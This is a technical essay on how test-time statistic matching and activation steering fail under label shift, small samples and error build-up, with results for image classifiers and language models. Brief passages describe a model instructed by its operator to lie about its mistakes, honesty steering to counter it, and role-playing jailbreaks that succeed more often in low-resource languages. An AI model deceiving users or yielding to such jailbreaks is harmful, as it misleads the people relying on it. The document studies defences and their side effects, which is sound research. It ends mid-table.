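Taking logarithms gives x = −ln(9)/4, or about −0.55, and a classifier that cuts there scores 98.8%.

On a test set with an even mix, the mean is already 0 and the variance already 5, so matching changes nothing. If a change in lighting subtracts 3 from every reading, matching fully restores the original readings.

| Inputs | Accuracy without matching | Accuracy with matching |
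|---|---|---|
| Even mix, readings unchanged | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Even mix, 3 subtracted from every reading | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| 90% class A, readings unchanged | 97.7% | 69.0% |
| 90% class A, 3 subtracted from every reading | 24.3% | 69.0% |

A balanced benchmark covers only the top two rows, so an engineer who relied on it would conclude that matching sometimes helps a great deal and never does harm. The bottom row shows that matching can introduce this error and still be worth using if the fault it repairs is bad enough.

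### A rare group that needs a different correction

A rare group can lose accuracy even if the mix of inputs never changes. Suppose something has raised x by 1.0 on 98% of inputs and left the other 2% unchanged, with both classes equally common in each group. The pooled mean has risen by 0.98, so matching the original mean subtracts 0.98 from x on every input. This leaves x 0.02 too high for the common group and 0.98 too low for the rare one.

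With the same classifier, accuracy rises from 92.0% to 97.7% on the common group but falls from 97.7% to 92.2% on the rare group. Overall accuracy rises from 92.1% to 97.6%, which hides the drop on the rare group.

For a group with share p, the pooled correction is wrong by (1 − p) times the difference between the shift everyone else needs and the shift the group needs. As the group gets smaller, the error for that group approaches the full difference, and the group's weight in the average shrinks.

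Burns and Steinhardt give a related case in which half of a class lies in a cluster around −9 and half in a cluster around −1, and the classifier cuts at 0. If the far cluster grows to three quarters of the class, the class mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Restoring the old mean and variance moves the near cluster from −1 to about +1.9, across the boundary. This happens even though the class is as common as before and the method matches each class separately.

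Different parts of one input can also need different corrections, but batch normalisation pools each channel's statistics over every position in every picture in a batch. When Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of test images and kept the central quarter of the area, matching the statistics lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. The black border shifted the channel means from their usual values, so the correction rescaled the centre, which had needed no correction.

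### How image classifiers failed

The experiments with image classifiers date mostly from 2021 to 2024 and use networks that are now old. They remain the clearest measurements of this failure because researchers could control the mix of classes and measure accuracy directly.

Burns and Steinhardt first tested matching on the usual balanced test sets. It raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 72.3% to 83.6%, but lowered it on clean ones from 94.8% to 92.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell because the training pictures had been randomly cropped and flipped and the test pictures had not. Computing the new statistics on cropped and flipped pictures prevented the loss. The researchers then restricted the corrupted test set to fewer and fewer classes, and with one class left, accuracy under matching fell below 50%.

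Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, studied methods that do more than match statistics. One of them, TENT, recomputes the batch statistics, then trains the scale and shift of each normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident. The team built 12 test scenarios with different mixes and orders of images, tuned TENT for each one and tried those settings on all 12. Settings tuned for one scenario lowered accuracy on another by up to 66 points compared with leaving the network alone. When the team chose settings for the best average across scenarios, none of the existing methods beat the unadapted network.

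These failures can also go unnoticed. Boudiaf and colleagues ran TENT on images sorted by class, at three learning rates. Accuracy collapsed at two of them, but the confidence measure that TENT optimises gave no usable sign of which runs were failing. Identifying them required the true labels, which an operator would not have.

Their own method, LAME, adjusts only the network's output probabilities and leaves its activations unchanged. For each batch, it computes new probabilities that stay close to the classifier's own and give similar images similar labels. This makes it conservative, but it works best when neighbouring images often share a class.

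Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured how much the order of images matters. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an unadapted classifier had an error rate of 42.3%. Recomputing batch statistics cut this to 21.6% when the classes were well mixed, but raised it to 73.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. LAME did better on the ordered stream, with an error rate of 36.2%, than on the mixed one, at 44.1%.

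Matching also raised error rates on data with a natural order. In driving video with artificial rain, the error rate rose from 12.3% to 35.4%. Video from a car on a motorway shows little except other cars for minutes at a time. The error rate rose from 62.6% to 68.6% for motion sensors worn in daily life, and from 50.2% to 56.0% for data from the wearers' phones.

Gong and colleagues call the cause "over-whitening". Averaging over a batch should cancel the content of individual images and leave only what they share, such as blur or poor light. If most of the images show cars, the mean also includes the features that make a car recognisable, and subtracting it removes them.

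Their remedy starts from the stored training statistics and corrects them separately for each image, and only when that image is clearly abnormal:

μ_used = μ_train + ψ(μ_image − μ_train; αs), with s = σ_train/√L

Here μ_image is the channel's mean over the L positions in one image, and s is how much that mean would normally vary by chance. The function ψ sets any difference smaller than αs to zero and reduces larger differences by αs. With σ_train = 1, L = 64 and the recommended α = 4, the tolerance αs is 0.5. An image whose channel mean is off by 0.3 gets no correction, and one that is off by 2 gets a correction of 1.5. The method corrects the variance in the same way.

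This brought the error to 24.6% on both streams, because an image's result no longer depends on its neighbours. Adding a memory of 64 recent images, balanced by predicted class, brought the error to 21.1% on the ordered stream and 20.1% on the mixed one. But developers must train the network with these layers in place.

### Later layers and class-specific channels

Vianna and colleagues varied the number of classes and the amount of corruption together. They gave a classifier batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared its accuracy before and after it recomputed its statistics.

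| Classes in the batch | Clean pictures, before | Change after matching | Severely corrupted pictures, before | Change after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.5% | −1.6 points | 53.1% | +25.2 points |
| 5 | 94.9% | −15.2 points | 56.5% | +9.0 points |
| 3 | 95.2% | −32.4 points | 55.4% | −3.5 points |
| 1 | 95.0% | −75.1 points | 59.2% | −42.2 points |

When the inputs include all ten classes, matching the statistics does little harm on clean images and helps a lot on corrupted ones. With only five classes present, it helps only if the corruption is severe.

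The liver ultrasound data shows that matching can lower accuracy even on an evenly balanced test set. On new images from the same hospital, 84% of them showing fatty livers as in the training set, matching raised accuracy slightly, from 82.3% to 83.1%. On an even mix it lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 67.2%, and on healthy livers alone from 51.6% to 21.9%. The scanner and patient population were the same throughout. A classifier is protected when the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set, whatever that mix was.

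The class that dominates a batch is harmed most. Vianna and colleagues explain that in the last layers, each class forms a tight cluster in its own direction, roughly perpendicular to the others. The mean of a batch of mostly cats therefore lies near the cat cluster. Subtracting it moves the cats back along the direction that identifies them as cats, and hardly affects the directions that identify dogs or lorries. In early layers, which respond to edges and colours, the clusters overlap and the mean depends much less on the mix of classes.

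Experiments support this account. Vianna and colleagues matched only the layers up to a chosen depth. As they increased that depth, accuracy on unbalanced batches fell slowly at first, then faster towards the end of the network. Burns and Steinhardt had already found that leaving the last 16 of 37 normalisation layers unmatched kept accuracy high even with a single class, but leaving the first 16 unmatched did not help.

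Individual channels differ as well. The channels that matching changed most for a batch of aeroplanes were often not the ones it changed most for a batch of cats. Vianna and colleagues therefore give each channel a sensitivity score for each class before the model goes into use:

score = (μ_train − μ_class)² + (σ_train − σ_class)²

The mean and standard deviation marked "class" come from training images of that class alone. In Hybrid-TTN, the most class-sensitive channels keep their stored statistics and the rest take new ones. The share of channels that keep their stored statistics rises steadily from none in the first normalisation layer to all in the last. Hybrid-TTN estimates the class mix from the rough predictions of a first pass, then uses that estimate to weight the scores in a second pass.

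On clean single-class batches, Hybrid-TTN reduced the loss from 75.1 points to 8.0. On balanced, severely corrupted batches, it kept most of the benefit, with a gain of 23.1 points instead of 25.2. Choosing channels at random on the same depth schedule gave a single-class loss of 21.9 points, so the depth schedule accounts for much of the improvement and the choice of channels for a good part of the rest. The remaining eight-point loss is still considerable, because clean images did not need the correction.

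Vianna and colleagues also tested LAME, which assumes that the images in a batch belong together and can fail when they do not. On balanced batches of severely corrupted images, it lost 35.9 points. On ultrasound images of healthy livers alone, its accuracy was near zero.

The training data can be lopsided too. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on data in which a few classes were much more common than the rest, then changed the class proportions at test time. When this label shift was severe, most adaptation methods did worse than the unadapted classifier, even though the team had trained that classifier with a loss function that compensates for unequal class sizes. Methods that reward confident predictions tend to reinforce any existing bias towards the most common training classes.

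### The 2026 study of CLIP

More recent models do not always collapse in this way. CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions of the possible classes. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP during use. They tested label shift on the methods that carry information from one image to the next, using streams in which images of the same class were grouped more and more closely. The methods became less accurate as the grouping increased, but most stayed close to the accuracy of unadapted CLIP.

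Huang and colleagues attribute this stability to the broad information CLIP encodes about what class names mean. Another likely reason is that the version they tested is a transformer and so has no batch statistics to recompute. The result is encouraging for CLIP, but it does not show that matching a population mean is safe.

The study also confirms that the benefits are narrow. Of the methods that trained CLIP's normalisation layers, the best raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 25.5% to 35.0%, but on natural variations, such as sketches and newly collected photographs, only from 57.2% to 57.9%.

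Two methods that estimate the current mix of classes and use it as evidence did better as the streams became more ordered. One of them, MOON, reached 71.0% when the classes arrived one at a time. This agrees with the two-class calculation, where the best response to a 90/10 mix was to favour the common class.

### An English threshold in 30 other languages

Activation capping raises a chatbot's position on the Assistant Axis whenever it falls below a fixed threshold. Lu and colleagues derived both the axis and the threshold from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested whether the axis and threshold suit other languages. They had a language model translate 30 role-playing prompts and 50 questions into 30 languages, then repeated the extraction in each language on Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the original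 capping study.

The axis changed with the language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent extractions of the axis had a cosine similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference between languages.

To test the threshold, Yoo and colleagues took the model's average activation in each language when it answers ordinary questions without playing a role. They measured each average's component along the English axis in the layers that the cap adjusts, then subtracted the English threshold. Only English was above the threshold. Of the 30 languages below it, those with the least text on the web were generally furthest below.

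A cap with the English settings would therefore leave the model's typical answer unchanged in English but alter it in every other language tested. This resembles the case of the rare group that needed no correction, but the group here includes most of the world's languages. Lu and colleagues checked for lost ability on four benchmarks, all in English, so their finding of no loss is little evidence of what a Swahili speaker would experience.

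This does not show that the cap would make the model worse at Swahili, because Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap or measure any abilities under it. Part of the displacement may also be a real safety problem. A model that starts nearer the role-playing end in Swahili may be easier to push into a harmful character, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with little training data. In that case, a safety team might want to raise the activation. But the cap responds only to the low value, which can occur because the model has drifted out of character or merely because the user wrote in Swahili.

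The English axis still has its intended effect in other languages. Yoo and colleagues tested plain steering, which adds the axis at every input instead of capping it, against a role-playing jailbreak in nine languages. The rate of clearly harmful answers fell from 51.1% to 22.9%, and strong steering worked about equally well with the English axis and with each language's own. A method could therefore do well on a multilingual safety test while its side effects go undetected. No human checked the translations, which matters most for the lowest-ranked languages.

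### Neutral text on the wrong side of a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a measured loss of ability. The researchers wanted to restore honesty in a model whose operator had instructed it to lie. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user then asked about it. The model answered each one twice, once when told to be truthful and once when told to deflect. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the two sets of activations to get an honesty direction and a boundary, m.

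Two of their three methods act only on tokens whose component along this direction, ρ, falls below m. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves such a token to a fixed target:

ρ' = μ_honest + ασ_honest

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it by an amount that depends on how far below the boundary it was:

ρ' = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

On Llama-3.3-70B, StTP lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, and StMP lowered it to 78.9%, although both should in principle leave harmless text alone. StTP's loss of about 16 points was larger than that of the third method, which adds the same vector to every token and lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

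The researchers trace the loss to neutral tokens. The honesty boundary separates confessions from evasions, but a chemistry exam question is neither. In Llama, tokens from ordinary prompts happened to fall below or near this boundary, so StTP treated them as dishonest and corrected them.

The two formulas explain why the damage differed so much. StTP moves every token that fails the test to the same value, however narrowly it fails, while StMP barely moves a token that only just fails. Suppose a neutral token lies 0.1 below the boundary, and honest answers average 1 above it with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the working strengths, α was 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. StTP would move the token to 1 + 36 × 0.1 = 4.6 above the boundary, far beyond any honest answer. StMP would add 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8, leaving it 0.7 above.

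Some of StMP's advantage comes from its smaller effect on honesty. On a scale from 0 to 100, the lying model scored 24 for honesty. StMP raised this to 62, and StTP raised it to 77.

The failure was also specific to one model and one trait. With a direction for compassion, StTP lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 4 points, and with the honesty direction it preserved Qwen3.6-27B's abilities. Nobody fitted the boundary to ordinary text, so it is partly luck whether such text falls on the safe side, and a good result on one model is weak evidence about the next. MMLU revealed the problem here because neutral text of all sorts was affected. If only a few subjects had fallen below the boundary, the total score would have dropped much less.

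### Where the analogy with label shift holds

The classifier and language-model results share a mechanism. A method treats a difference in activations as a sign of a fault, but the difference can have a harmless cause, such as the class of a picture, the language of a question, or a topic that has nothing to do with honesty. The correction then removes or overrides something that later layers use. In both fields, tests are least likely to reveal this problem when their inputs resemble the calibration set.

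However, a classifier that recomputes its statistics from each batch does the most harm to inputs that are common at that moment, whereas a language model with fixed statistics does the most harm to inputs that were rare or missing in the calibration set. If Welsh grows from 1% to 20% of requests, each Welsh answer changes exactly as much as it did before, but there are more of them. The 98/2 example is therefore a better model of the danger for language models than the 90/10 one.

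Neither language-model case is label shift in the strict sense, which requires that every kind of input was present from the start and still looks the same. Neutral exam questions were absent from the honesty scenarios, so they are closer to a new class. A question in Swahili can pose the same task as its English version but produce different activations, which is closer to covariate shift.

The classifier figures also can't be used to estimate the size of the loss in a language model. Test-time batch normalisation changes every channel at every normalisation layer, while a cap or an honesty threshold changes one direction in one or several layers. In the two-class example, the error rate can be calculated directly from the displacement of 1.6, but no such formula exists for a language model, whose later layers may be unaffected by a displacement or may amplify it. The finding that late layers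 are the most sensitive may apply to language models, since capping worked best in the later part of the network, but it comes from classifiers, whose last layers separate a fixed list of classes.

Linear-AcT is more like batch normalisation than these threshold methods are, because it adjusts each channel separately. Its evaluation did not break down results by language or subject, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the correction is for text unlike the method's toxic and harmless samples.

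## What happens when the statistics come from few samples?

The calculations so far assumed that the mean and variance of the inputs were known. In practice, engineers estimate both from a limited number of examples, and the estimates differ from the true values by chance even when the examples come from the right population.

### The size of the sampling error

If a channel has standard deviation s, the average of n independent readings typically differs from the true mean by s/√n. For Gaussian data, the estimated variance typically differs from the true variance by √(2/(n − 1)) times that variance.

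| Examples | Typical error of the mean | Typical error of the variance | Highest possible rank of the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 s | 82% | 3 |
| 64 | 0.13 s | 18% | 63 |
| 200 | 0.07 s | 10% | 199 |

This holds only if the readings are independent. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so a thousand tokens from ten texts give a much less precise estimate of the mean than a thousand tokens from a thousand texts.

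Covariances need far more data. For a layer with 4,096 channels, 200 examples supply only 819,200 numbers to estimate the covariance's 8.4 million distinct entries. After subtracting the mean, n examples can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, which is the rank in the last column. With 200 examples, the estimated covariance therefore has zero variance in at least 3,897 of the 4,096 directions.

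If the source covariance comes from too few samples, it has zero variance in some directions. Its square root then has no inverse, so the full transport map cannot be computed. If only the reference covariance comes from too few samples, the map exists, but it flattens the activations in the 3,897 directions where the reference has zero variance and erases any information they carried. Unlike matching one channel at a time, this map cannot be reversed. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every variance, which means assuming a variance for the directions the samples did not measure.

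A related problem occurs in image classifiers. In *CAFA*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a network during use so that the mean and covariance of each test batch matched those of the training images. This moved the test images closer to their own class but also to the other classes, and accuracy fell. Matching each class separately might have avoided this, but a batch holds too few images of any one class to estimate its statistics. *CAFA* therefore computes class statistics beforehand from training images, 5% of which were enough. It then pulls each test image towards the class the network predicts for it and away from the rest.

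### Small batches are also unbalanced

*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) introduces a correction called DART. Jang and Chung varied the batch size on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with all ten classes equally common. The unadapted classifier scored 71.7% at every batch size.

| Batch size | Matching | Matching with DART | TENT | TENT with DART |
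|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5% | 74.3% | 19.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 80.4% | 37.6% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 82.0% | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| 32 | 83.4% | 83.5% | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| 64 | 84.5% | 84.6% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| 200 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |

Matching the batch statistics adds 13.5 points at a batch size of 200 but gives no benefit at a batch size of 4. Small batches hurt TENT's performance much more because it also trains the network on predictions made with the poor statistics from those batches.

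Much of the sampling error comes from the mix of classes in each batch. Although the stream as a whole is balanced across ten classes, a batch of four can contain at most four of them, and about half of all such batches contain some class more than once.

In the earlier two-class example, with class means at +2 and −2 and both classes equally common, matching the mean of each random batch of four inputs to the training mean lowers overall accuracy from 97.7% to 88.7%. Three eighths of the batches contain two inputs from each class, and accuracy on those is 99.0%. Half of the batches split three to one, and accuracy on those is 90.7%. The remaining eighth contain only one class, and accuracy on those is 50%. With batches of 64, overall accuracy is 97.3%.

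DART's results support the same conclusion. Before deployment, Jang and Chung train a small extra network on batches of training images with many different class mixes. The network receives a batch's average predicted class mix and a measure of how confident the predictions are, and it learns to adjust the class scores to correct the errors that matching causes. It cannot reduce ordinary noise in the mean, yet it recovers about three points for plain matching at batch sizes of 4 and 8, so at least part of the loss there must come from uneven classes.

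### One image at a time

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, had already identified small batches as one of three conditions that make batch normalisation's estimates unreliable, along with mixed corruptions and an uneven mix of classes. They tested the extreme case, a batch size of 1, on heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures. TENT lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. With only one picture in the batch, each normalisation layer subtracts that picture's own channel averages, which removes much of what distinguishes it from other pictures.

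Layer normalisation and group normalisation do not use batch statistics, so switching to them removed one cause of failure, but it exposed another. On a transformer with layer normalisation, TENT raised average accuracy over 15 types of corruption from 29.9% to 47.7%. The average does not show that accuracy fell from 6.7% to 1.0% on pictures with shot noise and from 26.5% to 16.9% on pictures with frost.

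Niu and colleagues traced these failures to a few pictures that produce very large gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. In a failing network they tracked, the gradients jumped and then shrank to almost nothing, by which time the network was giving nearly every picture the same label. Their method, SAR, skips pictures for which the network's predictions are very uncertain. It also steers training towards weights where a bad update does little harm, and restores the original weights if the predictions become too confident. SAR reached 56.3% on the same transformer, and 36.4% on shot noise. The restoring step is still needed, because the other two parts alone left the transformer unstable on frosted pictures at a batch size of 1, according to a follow-up paper, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025).

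Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, tested 12 batch sizes from 1 to 2,048 on sets of pictures that change over the years. With single images, adapting the batch statistics cut accuracy from 68.9% to 3.5% on satellite photographs sorted into 62 kinds of land use, and from 56.6% to 11.1% on product and vehicle pictures in ten classes. Larger batches did not always restore the lost accuracy. The method scored 67.6% on the satellite images in batches of 64 and 45.7% on the product and vehicle pictures in batches of 100, both still below the unadapted networks. A larger sample gives a more accurate mean, but this helps little if matching cannot undo the change in the pictures.

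The paper's own method, STAD, leaves the normalisation layers unchanged and tracks how the typical final-layer activations of each class drift over time. It scored 68.9% on single satellite images, with no loss or gain in accuracy.

### Mixing in the training statistics

The standard correction for small batches is a compromise between old and new statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used a weighted average:

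μ_used = (N·μ_train + n·μ_batch)/(N + n)

The variance is calculated the same way. n is the number of test pictures, and N is the number of pictures the training statistics are weighted as. Setting N = 0 gives plain matching, and with a very large N, the test batch has almost no effect.

Suppose the training mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and a corruption has moved the true mean to 0.25. An unadapted layer is off by 0.25. The mean of four pictures is typically off by 0.5, so plain matching doubles the error. With N = 16, the mix gives the batch a fifth of the weight, and the typical error is 0.22, slightly better than without adaptation. If the corruption has moved the mean by a full standard deviation, plain matching does best, with an error of 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the mix and 1 without adaptation.

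The general formula for a shift of size δ has two parts:

expected squared error = (N²δ² + n·s²)/(N + n)²

The first term comes from keeping the old mean and the second from sampling noise. Both appear in an error bound that Schneider and colleagues prove. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero shows that the error is smallest when N = s²/δ², whatever the batch size. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they recommend N between 8 and 128, which is therefore best for shifts of about 0.35 to 0.09 standard deviations. Because δ is unknown in advance, they chose N by trying values on four types of corruption held out of the main test.

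The mix worked well on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Plain matching needed about eight pictures to do as well as no matching, but the mix with N = 16 helped even with a single picture. Batches of eight raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6%, close to the 50.7% it reached with all 50,000 pictures. The largest network tested, which had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, did not benefit. Plain matching raised its corruption error slightly, from 45.7 to 47.3.

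The formula also treats the batch as a random sample. If a batch has 200 pictures, all of cats, N = 16 still gives the batch 93% of the weight, and the cat pictures lose nearly as much as they do under plain matching.

### Calibration sets for language models

Language-model methods usually rely on fixed statistics, which don't depend on how many requests the model handles at a time. The same sampling error enters every answer, so it does not average out over later batches.

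The closest classifier experiment is in *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025), a benchmark for phones and other small devices. Such a device might adapt its classifier once, on whatever pictures it has stored, and then leave it unchanged. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, TENT and SAR gave no improvement with 512 pictures or fewer. SHOT, which trains the network on its own best guesses at the labels, needed more than 64 pictures to give an improvement. With 128, it raised accuracy from 26.9% to 37.1%.

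The same classifier scored 45.3% on the 128 pictures used for adaptation, so testing on the calibration examples overstated its accuracy by eight points. Danilowski and colleagues also tried leaving classes out of the adaptation data. SHOT scored 57.4% on all ten classes after adapting to two of them, and over 70% after adapting to nine. Each added class brought 960 more pictures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more pictures. All three methods train weights, so they are an imperfect guide to methods that only shift activations.

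Calibration sets for language models vary widely in size. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, Activation Addition subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the difference over many such pairs. LinEAS used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. With samples of that size, a channel that does not differ between the two kinds of text will typically appear, by chance, to differ by a quarter of a standard deviation.

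These small errors add up across thousands of channels. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent channels, each with standard deviation 1, and the true difference in means has length 10. With n examples on each side, noise adds 8,192/n on average to the squared length of the estimated vector.

| Examples on each side | Length of the estimated vector | Cosine similarity to the true one |
|---|---|---|
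| 4 | 46 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 12 | 0.84 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real channels are correlated and real differences may be larger, but they fit a pattern that *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports. With more contrasting examples, the raw steering vector became shorter but worked better. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose and broke down at higher strengths. If much of a vector is noise, raising the strength amplifies the noise too.

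*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly a steering vector's direction stabilizes as more pairs are used. For each of 36 datasets, it compared a vector computed from 500 pairs with vectors computed from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and the study concludes that about 150 are enough. Drawing the subsets from the same 500 pairs somewhat inflates the similarity. Even at 0.95, a vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.31 perpendicular to the reference direction. That component may have little effect on the behaviour the vector is meant to change but still affect an ability that depends on a different direction.

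More examples do not always help. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) estimated a direction separating correct from incorrect answers in five models, to score answers rather than to steer the models. Going from 50 examples to 100 lowered the signal-to-noise ratio in every configuration tested and did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that the larger sets included more borderline questions, which blurred the average.

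The choice of estimator also matters. Instead of the difference in means, some methods use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the examples vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that this direction can be nearly perpendicular to the intended one. If every pair of examples differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no variance, so principal component analysis of them could not recover that vector.

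All four studies measured the direction itself or how well it did its intended job. None tested whether the choice of calibration examples determined which unrelated abilities the model kept or lost, which is what someone who relies on a rare ability would need to know.

Such a user may also be missing from the set. A random sample of 200 requests has a 13% chance of missing a task that makes up 1% of traffic, and a 98% chance of missing one that makes up 0.01%. Even if the task appears once or twice, it barely changes the average, so the correction would still suit the majority.

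A large sample can't make up for a narrow choice of texts. The activation-capping threshold came from 912,000 responses, enough to make sampling error negligible, but the model's typical answers in languages other than English still fell below the threshold. Collecting more English text would make the threshold more precise without closing that gap.

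## Do the errors build up over time?

A correction estimated once puts the same error into every answer. A method that keeps adjusting the network during use can do worse, because each mistake can change the network and so make the next mistake more likely. A simple equation shows when this matters:

e_next = a·e_now + b

Each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a fresh error b. If a is 0, the error stays at b. It levels off at 2b if a is 0.5 and at 10b if a is 0.9. If a is 1.1, it passes 1,000b within 50 steps.

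An error can carry over through the weights if the network trains during use, or through running statistics if the network's own predictions determine how they change. In a language model, it can also carry over through generated text, because that text becomes part of the model's input.

### How TENT trains on its own predictions

TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, is the standard example of training during use. For each batch of images it does the following:

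1. Each normalisation layer computes the batch's mean and standard deviation, then applies its learned scale γ and shift β.
2. The network gives every class a probability p for each image. These are its predictions for the batch.
3. TENT computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p ln p, and averages it over the batch. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.
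4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy.

The new γ and β take effect on the next batch. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. TENT works because confident predictions are more often right. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%, while recomputing the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%.

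Nothing in H depends on the right answer, however. Suppose a classifier computes a score z = γx + β and gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that it answers A when z is positive. Then:

∂H/∂z = −z·p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes every score further from zero. All the inputs share one β, so β moves by the average push. Suppose a batch has three inputs that score +2 and one that scores −2. Each push has size 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21, and the average is 0.105 towards A. With a learning rate of 1 and γ held fixed, β rises by 0.105. An input that would have scored −0.1 and been labelled B now scores +0.005 and is labelled A. It also stops pushing β down. Real learning rates are thousands of times smaller, but a long stream contains many thousands of steps.

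The process can end with the classifier giving every input the same answer. If β reaches 10, the two kinds of input score 12 and 8, the classifier labels them all A, and the entropy of each prediction is about 0.003 or less. Lower entropy is better by TENT's measure, so this useless classifier rates above the original, which told the two kinds apart but had an entropy of 0.37.

A single prediction has this trivial solution, so Wang and colleagues optimise over whole batches. This helps if the batch is mixed, because the pushes towards different classes largely cancel. But in an illustration by Boudiaf and colleagues, two batches containing only one class push the decision boundary away from that class and all the way past the other, so the network mislabels examples of the other class when they arrive.

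Balanced batches do not guarantee safety either. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a two-dimensional example with equally common classes and processed all 300,000 points in one batch. With moderate noise nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes, TENT found a good boundary and stayed there. With stronger noise, it found the good boundary, then moved to one that relied on the noise and gave confident but wrong predictions. Accuracy rose before it fell, so a short trial would have shown only the improvement.

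### What happened on longer streams

Early tests usually restored the original weights before each new type of corruption. Wang, Fink and colleagues left out this step in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022). They ran a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, through 15 types of severe corruption in a row, with 10,000 images of each. The table gives error rates.

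| Method | 1st corruption | 8th | 15th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.0% | 39.5% | 41.2% | 46.4% |
| Batch statistics recomputed | 42.1% | 34.9% | 41.2% | 35.4% |
| TENT | 37.2% | 58.4% | 90.4% | 60.9% |
| CoTTA | 40.1% | 32.8% | 33.5% | 32.5% |

TENT had the lowest error rate at the start and by far the highest at the end. CoTTA, the paper's own method, trains a "student" network to agree with a "teacher" whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. When the original network is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies. After each step, CoTTA also has a 1% chance of resetting each trained weight to its original value. On CIFAR-10, using the teacher lowered the average error rate from TENT's 20.7% to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding the resets lowered it to 16.2%.

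The team also ran a transformer that labels each part of a street scene through ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow images. The score measures how well the labelled regions overlap the true ones. TENT's score on night scenes fell from 40.2 in the first round to 29.8 in the tenth. Recomputing the batch statistics lowered the score in fog from 69.1 to 62.3, but that loss did not grow, and the score was still 62.3 in the tenth round.

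A network can also lose what it could do before the adaptation started. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured this by returning to clean ImageNet pictures after each type of corruption. When they never reset TENT, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures fell towards 0% after the first three types. Their method, EATA, skips images whose predictions are too uncertain or too similar to recent ones. It also adds a penalty for changing important weights:

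penalty = λ Σ ω(θ − θ₀)²

Here θ is a weight's current value, θ₀ is its original value, ω estimates how much the original network's predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength. EATA's accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to the original network's. On a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions at their highest severity, TENT lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%, while EATA raised it to 26.6%.

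The same carry-over produces TENT's benefits. On images with heavy Gaussian noise, TENT cut the error rate from 97.8% to 71.6% when it kept its changes from batch to batch. When Niu and colleagues reset it after every batch, the error rate was 85.4%, slightly worse than with recomputed statistics alone.

Press and colleagues then tested whether the newer safeguards keep working over time. They built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet pictures, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one corruption gradually fades into another while the difficulty stays constant. Their method, RDumb, selects images the way EATA does but omits EATA's penalty, and it restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

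| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million, easy | 7.5 million, medium | 7.5 million, hard |
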